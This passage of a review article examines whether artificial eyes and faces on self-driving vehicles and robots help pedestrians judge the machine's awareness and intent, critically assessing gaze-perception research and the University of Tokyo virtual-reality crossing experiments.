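# Eyes and Faces on Vehicles and Robots: Do Pedestrians Read Them as Signals of Intent?

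## How pedestrians judge an approaching vehicle, and why designers tried faces

Since the mid-2010s, car makers and researchers have proposed artificial eyes, smiles and animated faces for self-driving vehicles and mobile robots. People near such a machine have to work out whether it has detected them and what it will do next, and there may be no human driver whose expression they can read. An external human-machine interface, or eHMI, is any display, lamp, sound or moving part on the outside of an automated vehicle that communicates with people around it. A face on a car is one kind of eHMI and an example of anthropomorphic design, which gives a machine human features such as eyes, a mouth or first-person speech. Faces are a small part of the field. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) reviewed 620 publications and counted 47 with anthropomorphic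 concepts, compared with 163 with lights and 153 with screens or panels.

A woman is waiting to cross a two-lane city street at a spot with no traffic light. A car comes towards her at 40 km/h with nobody in the driver's seat. She has a few seconds to judge whether it will yield, meaning slow or stop to let her go first, and to decide whether to step out. She can still use implicit cues, which are information carried by the vehicle's movement, such as its speed, its distance and whether its nose dips under braking. But there is no driver to give her explicit communication, such as a glance, a nod or a wave.

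How much she has lost depends on how much drivers' faces matter in ordinary traffic, and researchers disagree about that.

### What people use now

Street observations suggest that pedestrians judge an approaching vehicle mainly by how it moves. Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2021), in *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, recorded 701 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles at six places in Leeds, Munich and Athens. Honking, flashed headlights and hand gestures were rare at every site. Some of the pedestrians answered questions just after crossing, and they mentioned the vehicle's behaviour more than signals from the driver. Dey and Terken (2017), in *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles*, coded video of busy streets and similarly found almost no explicit communication and no major role for eye contact.

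An observer on the pavement can easily count waves and honks but can hardly tell whether a driver and a pedestrian made eye contact. Onkhar, Bazilinskyy and colleagues (2021) criticized earlier studies for assuming eye contact instead of measuring it. Pedestrians believe eye contact matters, and road authorities in the United States and Canada advise them to make it with drivers before crossing.

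AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019), in *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers*, tested whether pedestrians can follow that advice. Of the 357 people surveyed, 66% said they try to make eye contact when crossing without a traffic light, and 79% thought they could see through a windscreen well enough to do it. They then viewed photographs of one car, taken from adult eye height at distances from 5 to 30 m and in nine kinds of light, from midday sun to night. Half of the participants had to say whether anyone was in the driver's seat, and the other half whether the driver was looking ahead or at the camera. "I can't see" made up 71% of the answers about the driver's presence and 87% of those about gaze. For gaze, the figure was 91% at 15 m and still 60% at 5 m. Participants who did judge the driver's gaze were right about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.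 By the end, the share who believed they could see through windscreens had dropped from 79% to 53%.

A car at 20 mph covers 30 m in 3.3 seconds, which AlAdawy and colleagues put below the shortest gap pedestrians will accept, so pedestrians have to decide whether to cross before they can see the driver. Josh Domeyer, a Toyota researcher who worked on the study, told Driving Vision News that pedestrians look away about one second before they cross.

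The paper concludes that in most encounters pedestrians decide solely on the vehicle's movement, but its photographs can't support so strong a claim. Participants viewed still pictures on home computers, and the calculation assumes that the car holds its speed. A car that brakes for a pedestrian may spend several seconds within 15 m of them, where seeing the driver's face could matter. Designers could avoid most of the glare by mounting eyes as big as headlamps outside the glass, but if pedestrians have been managing without seeing drivers' eyes, it is less clear what purpose artificial ones would serve.

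### Experiments on eye contact

Some of the evidence that people cite for eye contact runs in the opposite direction, from the pedestrian's gaze to the driver's foot. Nicolas Guéguen, Sébastien Meineri and Chloé Eyssartier published a field experiment of this kind in 2015. As the Association for Psychological Science's *Safe Crossings* describes it, four students waited at four crossings and either stared at the face of each approaching driver or looked just above the driver's head. Among 2,560 drivers, about 68% stopped when the student stared and 55% when the student did not. (The association's summary gives the 55% as drivers who did *not* stop, but its own overall stopping rates, 58% for male pedestrians and 65% for female ones, fit only the other reading.)

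The result needs independent confirmation. Retraction Watch's *Five studies from “Bust Size and Hitchhiking” author retracted* (2025) reported that a journal had withdrawn five of Guéguen's older papers over implausible methods and data, among other faults. The critic Nick Brown told the site that the problem affects dozens more. The crossing study is not one of the five, and Guéguen's university had cleared him of wrongdoing in 2019. Other researchers have found some support for the result. Ren, Jiang and Wang found in 2016 that drivers braked earlier for staged pedestrians who made eye contact. A 2022 replication by Myers and colleagues found that pedestrians' gestures made drivers yield more often at all three sites, and FORRT's *Effects of Pedestrian Prompts on Motorist Yielding at Crosswalks* lists it as successful.

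If all of this holds, it shows that drivers respond when pedestrians look at or signal to them. Eyes on a car would have to affect pedestrians instead.

To study that side, researchers disguise who is driving. In a ghost driver study, the real driver hides, often in a seat costume, so that the car appears to drive itself. In a variant, a sham driver sits behind the wheel while someone else steers. Rodríguez Palmeiro, van der Kint and colleagues (2018) used this variant on a closed road in the Netherlands for *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*. A passenger drove with a joystick while the person in the driver's seat paid attention, ignored the road or read a newspaper. In some runs the car carried "self-driving" signs. The researchers measured each of the 24 participants' critical gap, the smallest gap in which that person would start to cross. Neither the gap nor self-reported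 stress differed significantly between conditions, although most participants said afterwards that the car's appearance had influenced them. With 24 people, a modest effect could easily have gone undetected. Only about half of them thought the car ever drove itself. Nobody crossed the road, for safety reasons, according to Delta, the Delft university news site.

In a larger experiment by Faas, Stange and Baumann (2021), 65 pedestrians did cross, on a test site, while a supposedly self-driving car approached. They felt less safe when the driver was distracted or the windscreen was tinted than when they could see an attentive driver, but they did not start to cross significantly later. The differences in felt safety disappeared when the car carried an eHMI showing that it was in automated mode. *Crossing the street in front of an autonomous vehicle* (Sahaï, Labeye and colleagues, 2022) describes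 that eHMI as a set of continuously lit bands. So a plain light, with no face and no message about stopping, was enough to make people feel about equally safe whether or not they could see an attentive driver.

Both experiments compared an attentive driver with one who was absorbed in something else or out of sight, so the conditions differed in more than gaze. Onkhar, Bazilinskyy and colleagues (2022) isolated gaze and varied its timing in *The effect of drivers' eye contact on pedestrians' perceived safety*. Their 1,835 online participants watched animated videos of a small car approaching at 13 km/h and held down a key for as long as they felt safe to cross. In some videos the driver's head turned towards them, at a moment that varied between videos. When the driver began to look just as the car began to brake, 50% of participants were holding the key when the car stopped, compared with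 31% when the driver had not looked at them by then.

That is a large difference, and it is the best evidence that drivers' gaze influences pedestrians. But the effect was limited to a narrow window. People started reacting to the gaze only once the car was within 20 to 25 m. Before the car braked, the driver's gaze made no significant difference, and a driver who looked but did not slow down persuaded hardly anyone. When the car pulled away again, people began letting go of the key within 200 to 300 milliseconds whatever the driver was doing. The set-up probably also exaggerated the effect, because participants had been told that some drivers would make eye contact, the view was zoomed in, and nobody could get hurt.

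The findings conflict less than they seem to, because pedestrians decide most crossings by the vehicle's movement, while a driver's eyes can add information when the car is already slow and close and its next move is unclear. Sahaï and colleagues, for example, cite focus groups in which pedestrians described seeking contact with drivers when vehicles were turning, reversing or standing by, and in places where nobody was sure who had priority.

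### From missing driver to artificial face

Advocates of eHMIs usually argue that a car without an attentive driver leaves a "social interaction void" that needs filling, because drivers and pedestrians communicate by looking and gesturing. Sceptics reply that pedestrians rarely see or need the driver, so there is no void to fill. De Winter and Dodou (2022) set out both positions in *External human–machine interfaces* and count Onkhar's eye-contact result as evidence that the void exists. They also raise the possibility of a use for eHMIs unrelated to replacing the driver, which is to show an automated vehicle's plan for the next few seconds more precisely than any human driver can.

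A face is the most literal replacement for that of an absent driver, and it appeals partly because people already know how to read faces. Whether that skill carries over to a face on a bonnet or windscreen has to be tested. De Winter and Dodou observe that displays without words generally take some training or experience to understand.

A display's message matters as much as its form. An awareness signal shows that the machine has detected a person. For example, eyes on the car turn towards a woman at the kerb, or a lamp lights up on her side. An intent signal shows what the machine will do next, such as a front lamp that comes on when the car is about to stop. In *Ghost on the Windshield*, Rouchitsas and Alm (2022) call these "pedestrian acknowledgement" and "vehicle intention", and try to convey both with a virtual human character, an animated face or head shown on the vehicle in place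 of a driver.

Messages can also be allocentric, describing the vehicle ("I am giving way"), or egocentric, telling the pedestrian what to do ("Cross now"). Many human-factors experts and the current international guidance advise against instructions, because the car cannot control a second vehicle coming the other way, and a pedestrian may act on a message meant for someone else. The argument for instructions is that people understand them quickly, as they do a pedestrian light. Eyes that follow someone are an allocentric awareness signal. A smile is harder to classify, because it could mean that the car is yielding, that the pedestrian should cross, or only that the designers wanted the car to look friendly.

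### Why being seen is not enough

An automated car on a shopping street may detect dozens of people a minute and have reason to stop for one or two of them. Whether it yields depends on where they are heading, who has priority and how much room there is. Britain's Highway Code, for instance, now asks drivers turning at a junction to give way to pedestrians waiting to cross the road ahead of the turning car. *Yield Decisions And Perceived Right Of Way At Junctions* (2026) examines how this rule affects drivers. Midway along the same street, the same driver could see the same pedestrian just as clearly and be right to drive on.

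Eye contact sometimes makes a driver less likely to stop. Onkhar and colleagues quote the design writer Donald Norman on the traffic circles of Mexico City, where the trick was to avoid eye contact with other drivers. Once they knew he had seen them, they drove straight on and expected him to brake.

People nevertheless treat a driver's gaze as a sign that the car will stop for them. Participants were slower to release the key when the driver in Onkhar's videos kept looking at them as the car pulled away than when the driver looked away at that moment. A car whose eyes follow everyone its sensors detect could give the same false reassurance whenever it was not going to stop.

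### Four tests for a face

A face can work as a signal of intent only if people notice it before they commit to crossing, from wherever they are standing. Laboratory participants have little else to look at. In real traffic, Cefkin and colleagues found that pedestrians often did not notice the eHMI at all, according to de Winter and Dodou.

Pedestrians then have to understand the signal as the designer meant it. De Winter and Dodou report that participants have misread the word "GO", arrows and a red lamp, unsure whether the signal described the car's own action or was an instruction to them. Lee and colleagues cite their earlier study, in which people chose the same pulsing light and fast sound as the best signal for both "I am giving way" and "I will start moving".

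A signal can pass both tests and still not affect what pedestrians do, if they have already decided from the car's movement. It therefore matters whether they use the signal, which a questionnaire cannot show. In Faas's experiment, pedestrians felt differently about distracted drivers but set off at much the same moment.

Last, a display has to improve pedestrians' decisions. Making everyone readier to cross is an improvement only if the car is going to stop. To measure this, Onkhar and colleagues built a score that averages how often people felt safe while the car was braking or standing still with how often they did *not* feel safe while it was pulling away. The two highest scores came from videos in which the driver began to look as the car began to brake. The lowest score among videos with eye contact came from the one in which the driver began to look as the car drove off. Yet the average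 over all eleven videos with a yielding car was about 63%, with a standard deviation between videos of less than two points. The driver's gaze changed how often people felt safe by 19 points at one instant, but it barely changed the score for the whole encounter.

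## How artificial eyes on a vehicle work and what a pedestrian can see of them

Human drivers have to turn their eyes towards a pedestrian to see them clearly, so a glance is some evidence that the driver has noticed. An automated car's cameras can cover the whole street at once without turning. Hessels and Fang (2026) point out in *A visual perceptual perspective on gaze in social robotics* that a robot can look one way while its sensors monitor something elsewhere. Eyes on an automated car are therefore a display, like a lamp or a text panel, and software controls where they point.

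That display can help a pedestrian only if sensors detect the person, software picks whom the eyes should point at, and motors or a screen turn the eyes. The person then has to see where the eyes are pointing and work out what that means.

### From detection to a turned eye

Chang, Toda and colleagues (2017), in *Eyes on a car*, put eyes where the headlamps are on a virtual reality car. Pratticò, Lamberti and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing State-of-the-Art and Emerging Augmented Reality Interfaces*, explain that when the car's sensors detect a pedestrian who intends to cross, the eyes stare at that person to signal that the car will stop. Otherwise the eyes keep looking at the road. This rule assumes that software can recognize an intention to cross, and it uses the same movement to signal both awareness of the pedestrian and intent to stop.

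A year later, Jaguar Land Rover (2018) fitted large "virtual eyes" to driverless pods built by Aurrigo and ran them on a mock street in Coventry. The pods detected a waiting pedestrian and appeared to look straight at them. Engineers recorded how much people trusted the pod before and after this "eye contact". The company said its wider study of the pods had more than 500 test subjects but gave no results for the eyes. By its next announcement, Jaguar Land Rover (2019) had moved the same trust trials on to testing projections on the road.

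The best-known physical eyes belong to a golf cart at the University of Tokyo. According to the university's *Can eyes on self-driving cars reduce accidents?* (2022), researchers mounted two large motorized eyes on the front and covered the windscreen to make the cart look driverless. A hidden person drove it, and a team member aimed the eyes by remote control. The team could therefore test how people respond to eyes that always point the right way, but not whether a machine can point them. Takeo Igarashi, the professor in charge, said the team had built the simplest eyes it could because money was short, and hoped to connect them to self-driving software later.

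Igarashi's laboratory then automated the pointing. 銭, 呉 and colleagues, in *無人自動運転車における複数歩行者に向けた視線制御* (roughly, "Gaze control towards several pedestrians in a driverless car"), describe how it works:

1. A small, fast image-recognition network, YOLOv4-tiny, finds the pedestrians in a camera picture.
2. The software estimates each person's distance and picks the nearest, for up to five seconds, before moving to the next. People who are walking towards the car, moving fast or waving at it get priority.
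3. A simple linear formula turns the chosen person's position in the picture into an angle, and two servomotors in each eyeball rotate it, by up to 45 degrees on each axis.

The whole process took about 800 milliseconds on average, and longer with six or more people in view. It became unreliable in dim light or when people overlapped. A car at 30 km/h travels almost 7 m in 800 milliseconds. Within the five-second limit, it would travel 42 m and could pass a second pedestrian before its eyes turned to them.

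A more basic problem is that these eyes ran on their own detection software, separate from the recognition system that an automated car uses to drive. The team left linking the two to future work. Until they are linked, the eyes can point at a pedestrian whom the driving system has missed, falsely signaling that the car is aware of that person.

### How people judge where eyes point

People judge where someone is looking mostly from the position of the dark iris and pupil against the white of the eye. Psychologists have two main explanations for this. One is that observers compare the white areas on either side of the iris and judge the gaze to be direct when they match. The other is that observers use the pupil's distance from the centre of the eye to estimate how far the eyeball has turned. Under either explanation, a car's eyes need a large pale surface and a dark pupil that visibly moves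 across it.

A person can feel looked at even when the eyes don't point exactly at them. *How wide is the cone of direct gaze?* (Balsdon and Clifford, 2018) defines this cone as the range of gaze deviations that an observer accepts as looking directly at them. Linke and Horstmann (2024), in *New task–new results?*, measured it with a real person. A young woman sat 1.65 m from each observer and looked either straight at them or up to 13.9° to one side. The observers kept their eyes shut while she moved hers, then opened them and said whether she was looking at them. Among the 18 observers with usable data, the answer changed from yes to no at an average of 3.3° off-centre, which makes the cone 6.6° wide. The same observers also used a mouse wheel to move a dot that she followed with her eyes, until they just began or just ceased to feel looked at. This method gave a limit of 5.2° and a cone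 about 10.5° wide.

So the cone's width depends on both the method and the observer. On the yes-or-no task, individual limits ranged from 1.4° to 5.5°. Earlier experiments that Linke and Horstmann list produced cones 5° to 14° wide. Hessels and Fang put the usual range at 4° to 9°.

When people can't see the eyes well, the cone may get wider. *Autistic traits modulate the influence of face masks on gaze perception* gives distance and darkness as examples, and a pedestrian watching a car approach at dusk has both problems. Hessels and Fang likewise report that people tend to assume someone is looking at them when they are unsure. This is the wrong way to err in traffic, because a pedestrian who can't make out the car's eyes clearly will tend to believe it has seen them.

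A pedestrian also has to look almost straight at the eyes to read them. In experiments that Hessels and Fang review, observers 84 cm away became less accurate at judging gaze from the eyes alone once the eyes were more than 8° from where the observer was looking. At 3 m, the threshold was 4°. Further out in peripheral vision, people rely on which way the head is facing. A car has no separate head to turn, and its front faces down the road wherever its eyes point. Someone watching the car's wheels, or a second car in the far lane, may therefore learn nothing from its eyes.

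### Flat screens and solid eyeballs

Screens are the cheapest way to put eyes on a machine, but they suffer from the Mona Lisa effect. When the person in a picture gazes at the camera or the painter, viewers feel looked at wherever they stand, as Horstmann and Loth (2019), in *The Mona Lisa Illusion*, explain. (They also tested the painting itself and found that it doesn't produce the effect. Viewers judged her to be looking to their right, by an average of 15.4° according to Bielefeld University.)

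If you walk round to the side of a solid eyeball, the pupil appears to move towards one edge. If you do the same with a flat picture of an eye, the whole eye looks narrower but the pupil stays in the middle, with equal white on both sides. Eyes drawn looking straight out of a flat panel on a bonnet will therefore seem to look directly at a woman at the kerb, a man ten metres behind her and a cyclist on the far side of the street. If the drawn pupils move sideways, all three people see eyes that point past them to the same side, so a flat panel cannot appear to look at the woman alone.

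Distance probably makes this worse. Zavagno, Actis-Grosso and Daneyko (2022), in *Looking Into Mona Lisa's Smiling Eyes*, asked 30 people whether the woman in a high-quality print of the painting was looking at them, from six distances between 55 cm and 7.55 m. At the furthest distances, people had a robust impression that she was staring at them. This is somewhat at odds with Horstmann and Loth's finding, but it fits the general tendency to assume a direct gaze when the details are hard to see.

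A surface that bulges towards the viewer reduces the problem. Al Moubayed, Edlund and Beskow (2012), in *Taming Mona Lisa*, compared faces projected in two and three dimensions and described flat displays as severely limited in showing gaze accurately. *ExpressionBot* (2015), on a robot with an animated face, states that projecting the face onto a solid, human-shaped head significantly reduces the effect. The surface has to be convex, because people see the inside of a hollow mask as an ordinary face whose painted features appear to turn and follow them. *Perception Is All You Need* (2026) proposes using this illusion in low-cost robots for children, whose eyes would seem to follow the child without any sensor or motor. On a vehicle, a pupil painted inside a hollow headlamp would signal awareness to every passer-by, whether or not the vehicle had detected them.

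Better graphics can partly overcome the limits of a flat screen. In *Virtual Reflections on a Dynamic 2D Eye Model Improve Spatial Reference Identification* (2024), Krüger, Oshima and Fang added simulated reflections, like those on a real cornea, to eyes on a flat display and found that people became better at identifying what the eyes were looking at. In all conditions, the eyes also tracked the user's face, and participants judged the direction accurately although the screen didn't move. But the software tracked only one user and can redraw the eyes for only one known viewpoint, so two pedestrians at different angles see the same drawing.

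Solid eyeballs avoid this, but their motors have to survive rain, dirt and vibration on the front of a car. A possible compromise is a domed screen with a drawn pupil that moves across it. In *i-EyFuze*, Sejima (2026) built such an eye from a commercial hemispherical display and set it at about headlamp height.

### When a look can single out one person

Suppose two people stand at the kerb, 2 m apart and equally far from a car approaching at 30 km/h. The car has solid eyes that point exactly at the person on the left. Whether the person on the right also feels looked at depends on the angle between the two people as seen from the car, which is the arctangent of 2 m divided by the car's distance. This angle has to be compared with half the width of the gaze cone, because the gaze runs down the cone's middle. Half the width is 3.3° or 5.2° in Linke and Horstmann's two measurements.

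| Distance to the car | Time until it arrives at a steady 30 km/h | Angle between the two people | Neighbour feels looked at, with a 3.3° limit | Neighbour feels looked at, with a 5.2° limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 6.0 s | 2.3° | Yes | Yes |
| 30 m | 3.6 s | 3.8° | Borderline | Yes |
| 20 m | 2.4 s | 5.7° | No | Borderline |
| 10 m | 1.2 s | 11.3° | No | No |

The gaze begins to single out one of the two people at about 34 m with the narrower cone and about 22 m with the wider one. At those distances the neighbour is at the edge of the cone, where people are about as likely to say they are being looked at as not, so the vehicle must be closer to single out one person reliably. At 10 m the angle between the two people exceeds the full width of either cone, so no single gaze direction would make both feel looked at.

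The other limit is eyesight. An observer 1 to 2 m away can see iris shifts of less than 1 mm, according to Hessels and Fang. A 1 mm shift covers 3.4 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree) at 1 m and 1.7 at 2 m. A pupil that moves 5 cm on a car covers 5.7 arcminutes at 30 m, which is comfortably visible. At 50 m the same movement covers 3.4 arcminutes, so people should be able to see it from at least that far.

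But 5 cm is a large movement. An eyeball 30 cm across, about as big as a large headlamp, has to turn nearly 20° to move its pupil that far. From 30 m away, it turns less than 4° to point at the neighbour instead. This moves the pupil 1 cm, or 1.1 arcminutes, which is close to the finest detail a person with normal eyesight can resolve. At 10 m, the same change of target moves the pupil about 3 cm, or 10 arcminutes, which is easy to see. The visible difference shrinks roughly with the square of the distance, because from further away the eyes both turn less and look smaller. For this eyeball, the difference drops below 1.7 arcminutes at about 24 m.

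Acuity and the wider cone thus put the limit at about the same distance, a little over 20 m. From there, a car at a steady 30 km/h reaches the pedestrian in less than three seconds, and the Tokyo prototype's delay would take up 0.8 of them. If the car instead brakes gently, at 2 m/s², it needs about 17 m and just over four seconds to stop. The pedestrian then has longer to read the eyes, but can also see the car slowing down.

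Even a single pedestrian can find it hard to tell whether the eyes are pointed at her or at the road. Suppose she stands 3 m to the side of the car's path, and the eyes face the road ahead until the car detects her, as in the 2017 design. She is only 3.4° off the eyes' forward direction when the car is 50 m away, and 5.7° at 30 m. The eyes can therefore seem to be looking at her before they turn, and the change is small when they do. On a flat panel, eyes facing straight ahead would seem to be looking at her the whole way. The Tokyo cart's eyes turned aside when it was not going to stop, which is easier to tell apart from a direct gaze.

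These calculations extrapolate far beyond the laboratory results. The experiments used human-sized eyes at a few metres, and the studies that varied distance found that the cone kept about the same width only between 1 and 5 m, not at 30 m. Horstmann and Linke, in *Perception of direct gaze in a video-conference setting* (2022), found that the horizontal cone widened, within a range of 5.2° to 6°, when they made the picture of the face smaller. A car's eyes are also much further apart than a person's. If they are 1 m apart and turn in parallel, each one points half a metre to the side of a pedestrian, which is about 3° off at 10 m and nearly 6° at 5 m. Hessels and Fang note that people accept a considerable range of such angles as a direct gaze, but that research concerns human faces.

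Sejima's domed eye is meant to get round the problem by showing the pedestrian who has been detected. A camera films the person, software cuts out their figure and fills it in grey, and the display lays this silhouette over the pupil, about 25 times a second. Thirty students compared three versions on a mock crossing and chose the one that made them feel more recognized by the vehicle. The silhouette and pupil together beat the pupil alone by 17 choices to 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while the silhouette without a pupil lost to both. Questionnaire ratings favoured the combination more clearly. The vehicle was a small household robot that an experimenter drove for about 3 m, and the eye displayed its image only after the robot had stopped, so the students were judging whether a stationary machine had recognized them. A grey figure inside a pupil would be tiny at 20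 m, and two adults in winter coats might not be able to tell which of them it showed.

### What a look means

A pedestrian who sees that the eyes are pointing at her still has to interpret them. The look could mean "I see you", "I will stop for you" or "I am heading towards you", and different published designs use each of these meanings.

Jaguar Land Rover's announcement combined the first two, describing the pod's gaze as a signal that the pod had identified the pedestrian and intended to take avoiding action. Yet Pete Bennett, the manager who spoke for the research, wanted to know whether a vehicle should show people what it is going to do, or whether they would feel confident enough just knowing that it had recognized them. A rise in trust after eye contact could not have answered this question, since people might trust the pod more because they believed it would stop or only because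 they believed it had seen them.

The Tokyo team's crossing experiment also combined detection and stopping in one signal. The eyes pointed at the participant when the cart had detected them and was going to stop, and away when the cart had not detected them and was going to keep driving. With only these two positions, the eyes can't show that a car has detected someone but has good reason to drive on. Pointing them at that person would wrongly suggest that the car will stop, and pointing them away would wrongly suggest that it hasn't detected the person.

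The same laboratory has also used gaze for the third meaning. Turn signals can show left, right or straight on, but not which of two roads on the left a car will take. To address this, Gui, Toda and colleagues (2022), in *I am going this way*, mounted robotic eyes on a real car and pointed them where the car was heading, because people look where they are going. In a virtual-reality study, participants told five directions apart faster and with fewer errors using the eyes than using ordinary turn signals.

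The result shows that people can read more from a car's eyes than "at me" or "not at me". But the comparison favoured the eyes, because turn signals don't contain the information the task required. If the five directions were two roads on each side and one straight ahead, a participant who understood the turn signals perfectly would still have to guess between two roads on four trials out of five, and would be right 60% of the time. People also tend to overestimate how far a gaze is turned. In Linke and Horstmann's experiment, observers placed the point the woman was looking at about 80% too far to the side on average. If the same happens with a car's eyes, a 10° turn towards the nearer road could look like an 18° turn towards the next one. Designers could correct for this, but they would first have to measure the error on a car.

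Using gaze to signal direction also conflicts with using it to signal that the car will stop. Suppose a car is about to turn left into a side street, and a man is waiting to cross at the mouth of that street. Under the direction code, the car's eyes point into the street, and so roughly at him. Under the code in the crossing experiment, eyes in that position mean that the car will stop. He can't tell from the eyes which code applies, and wrongly assuming that the car will stop would put him in front of a moving car. Both studies came from the same laboratory in the same year, and each used a single code that suited its task.

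Sejima proposes other eye signals, including a gaze that shifts from the pedestrian to the far kerb to guide them across, and eyelids that close slowly as the vehicle brakes. A pedestrian who doesn't know the scheme could easily think the shifted gaze means that the car has stopped paying attention to them or is about to drive towards the far kerb.

One solution is to use the eyes only to indicate a person or place, and to convey the intention with a less ambiguous signal. Gui, Javanmardi and colleagues tested this on a driverless taxi in *"Text + Eye" on Autonomous Taxi to Provide Geospatial Instructions to Passenger*. Robotic eyes indicated whom or where the message concerned, and a text display stated what the taxi intended to do. In a study with life-size video projections, the combination increased the rate of successful pick-ups. This result may not apply to pedestrians crossing the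 road, because a passenger looking for a taxi has time to read a sentence and wants the car to come towards them.

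## Virtual-reality experiments on crossing in front of a car with eyes

The main evidence that eyes on a car help pedestrians comes from two virtual-reality experiments by Chia-Ming Chang, Takeo Igarashi and their colleagues. In 2017 they measured how quickly people decided whether to cross, and in 2022 they measured how often people made the wrong decision. In both experiments, the eyes turned to the participant only when the car was going to stop.

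### Decision times in 2017

In *Eyes on a car*, participants stood at a virtual crossing without traffic lights while a self-driving car approached, and decided as fast as they could whether to cross. They took 2.03 seconds on average when the car had eyes and 2.32 seconds when it had none. They also felt safer when the eyes looked at them. Rouchitsas and Alm (2019), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Communication*, report that most participants said the eyes had helped them decide. Pratticò and colleagues, however, report that some users found the eyes artificial and not reliable or safe enough, and link this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel at something almost human.

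The 0.29-second reduction in decision time is about a third of the standard deviation, which was nearly 0.9 seconds both with and without eyes. A car at 30 km/h travels 2.4 m in 0.29 seconds. That could matter at the kerb, but only if the faster decisions are correct at least as often. Rouchitsas and Alm list error rates among their measures, but their abstract reports improvements only in the speed of correct decisions and in felt safety.

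The time saved may also have had little to do with the eyes themselves. If the eyes turned before the car visibly slowed, participants could tell whether it would stop sooner than they could have from its movement. A lamp that lit up at the same moment might have saved as much time.

### Errors in 2022

Five years later, the team published *Can Eyes on a Car Reduce Traffic Accidents?* This time they used a 360-degree camera to film the golf cart with motorized eyes. According to New Atlas, the cart had eyes in two of the four clips. In one, they turned towards the camera and the cart stopped, and in the other, they turned away and it drove through. In the remaining two clips, the cart had no eyes and either stopped or drove through.

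Eighteen Japanese adults, nine women and nine men aged 18 to 49, watched the clips through a headset. They played someone in a hurry to cross a campus road away from any crossing or traffic light. Each went through the scenario 40 times, with the clips in random order and three seconds to decide each time. The researchers counted dangerous crossings, in which the participant chose to cross when the cart was not going to stop, and needless waits, in which the participant chose to wait when the cart was going to stop.

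Men made many dangerous crossings, and women made more needless waits. The eyes reduced both of these errors. Men's needless waits and women's dangerous crossings changed little, as Chang explained in the University of Tokyo's announcement.

That announcement contains no percentages. The figure in the press comes from *These Silly Eyes May Make Self-Driving Cars Safer, Researchers Say* (Holderith, 2022), which said that eyes could reduce unsafe crossings by "as much as 64%". The reduction was not statistically significant for women, so the figure is based on nine men. It is also a relative reduction, so it doesn't show how many fewer dangerous crossings there were. If the four clips came up equally often, each man saw the cart without eyes drive through ten times, which makes 90 decisions for the group. A drop from 50 dangerous crossings to 18 would be a 64% reduction, and so would a drop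 from 11 to 4. In the second case, one or two men could account for the whole difference of seven decisions.

The 64% figure measures a change in choices made inside a headset, not a reduction in accidents, despite the paper's title. The men still made at least 36% as many dangerous crossings with the eyes as without them, and in every one of those the eyes were pointing away from them. They may have misread the eyes, not looked at them, or understood the warning and ignored it because a filmed cart can't hit anyone.

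The participants' own explanations are inconclusive. Holderith reports that most of the men said the gaze direction made no difference to their decision, even though they made fewer dangerous crossings when the car had eyes. But according to the University of Tokyo, many men felt the situation was more dangerous when the eyes looked away. People can respond to a cue without recognizing its influence, so the participants' choices are better evidence here than the questionnaires. The women overwhelmingly said they felt safer with the eyes, but their dangerous crossings did not fall significantly. Some participants found the eyes cute, and others found them creepy.

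### Why men and women differed

Chang called the difference between men and women "very surprising and unexpected", although Chang's earlier work, listed on the project page of Gui and colleagues, includes a 2020 gender study of car-to-pedestrian interfaces. Because the researchers did not predict the difference, it needs to be confirmed with a new sample.

The difference between men and women may reflect their willingness to take risks more than their response to eyes. Someone who can't tell whether the cart will stop has to guess. Suppose a man crosses on 80% of such trials, whatever the cart is going to do. He crosses dangerously on 80% of the trials where the cart keeps going and waits needlessly on 20% of those where it stops. For a woman who crosses on 20% of trials, these rates are reversed. If both then get the same accurate signal and understand it equally well, his dangerous crossings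 and her needless waits can drop the most because they were the most frequent errors. The Tokyo team found roughly this pattern, and it fits Holderith's remark that the women were more careful about crossing to begin with.

Nine people per group are too few to distinguish this explanation from a real difference in how men and women read eyes. A significant improvement among men and a non-significant one among women do not show that the improvements differ. To show that, the researchers would have to compare the improvements directly, and with such small groups the comparison would be very imprecise.

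A sample of nine people provides limited evidence. In a sign test, which counts only how many people improved, at least eight of the nine would have to improve to reach the usual 5% threshold. If the eyes reduced dangerous crossings for 70% of all women and increased them for the rest, a sample of nine would pass the test only about one time in five. Repeated decisions from each participant allow finer tests, but ten decisions by one woman are weaker evidence about women in general than one decision from each of ten women. Chang also acknowledged that age and background might have influenced the responses.

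### A signal compared with no signal

A more basic limitation is that the team compared people who could see the correct answer with people who had to guess. According to the university's captions for the four scenarios, "the participant doesn't know" in both scenarios without eyes. The cart's movement evidently did not reveal the answer before participants had to choose.

If half the carts stop, someone who guesses is wrong on half of all trials on average, however bold or cautious they are. The man and woman in the example above each average 50% errors, because his 80% and 20% balance out, as do hers. Almost any accurate display that people understood would beat guessing, including a lamp or a piece of card that an assistant flipped over. The experiment shows that people can use a car's eyes to decide whether to cross, but not that the display helped because it looked like eyes.

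The experiment can't show how much the eyes add once the car has begun to slow down. One could defend the comparison because a driverless car without an eHMI gives pedestrians no explicit signal, but such a car still has to brake if it is going to stop. Someone at the kerb who can't yet tell what it will do can wait another second and watch, while Chang's participants had to answer within three seconds. The team wanted to imitate the situation of a pedestrian in a hurry, who might not wait.

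A fairer test would include a plain lamp that switches on at the same moment the eyes turn. If people made fewer errors with the eyes than with the lamp, the human form would explain some of the benefit. A condition with randomly moving eyes would also help show whether people follow a car's gaze even when it carries no information. The Tokyo group had compared eyes with other displays in a 2018 study using animated videos. People judged the car's intention most accurately from text, according to Rouchitsas and Alm.

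The eyes in the 2022 clips were also always accurate. That accuracy is especially hard to reproduce in the case that mattered most for the men, when the cart had not detected the pedestrian. ScienceAlert quotes the team's reasoning that if a car isn't looking at someone, "this implies that the car does not recognize the pedestrian". This was true in the clips because a member of the team aimed the eyes. A real car that has failed to detect a woman at the kerb can't deliberately aim its eyes away from her, because it has no information about where she is. Its eyes would rest on the road ahead or on another person near her, and from 30 m away she could mistake either for a direct gaze.

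The software could turn the eyes away from a pedestrian whom the car had detected but would not stop for. A wrong signal is more dangerous for a pedestrian the car has failed to detect, and the eyes would be turned away from that person only by chance. The men's improvement therefore depended on the averted gaze, which would be the least reliable part of the signal on a working vehicle.

### What a headset changes

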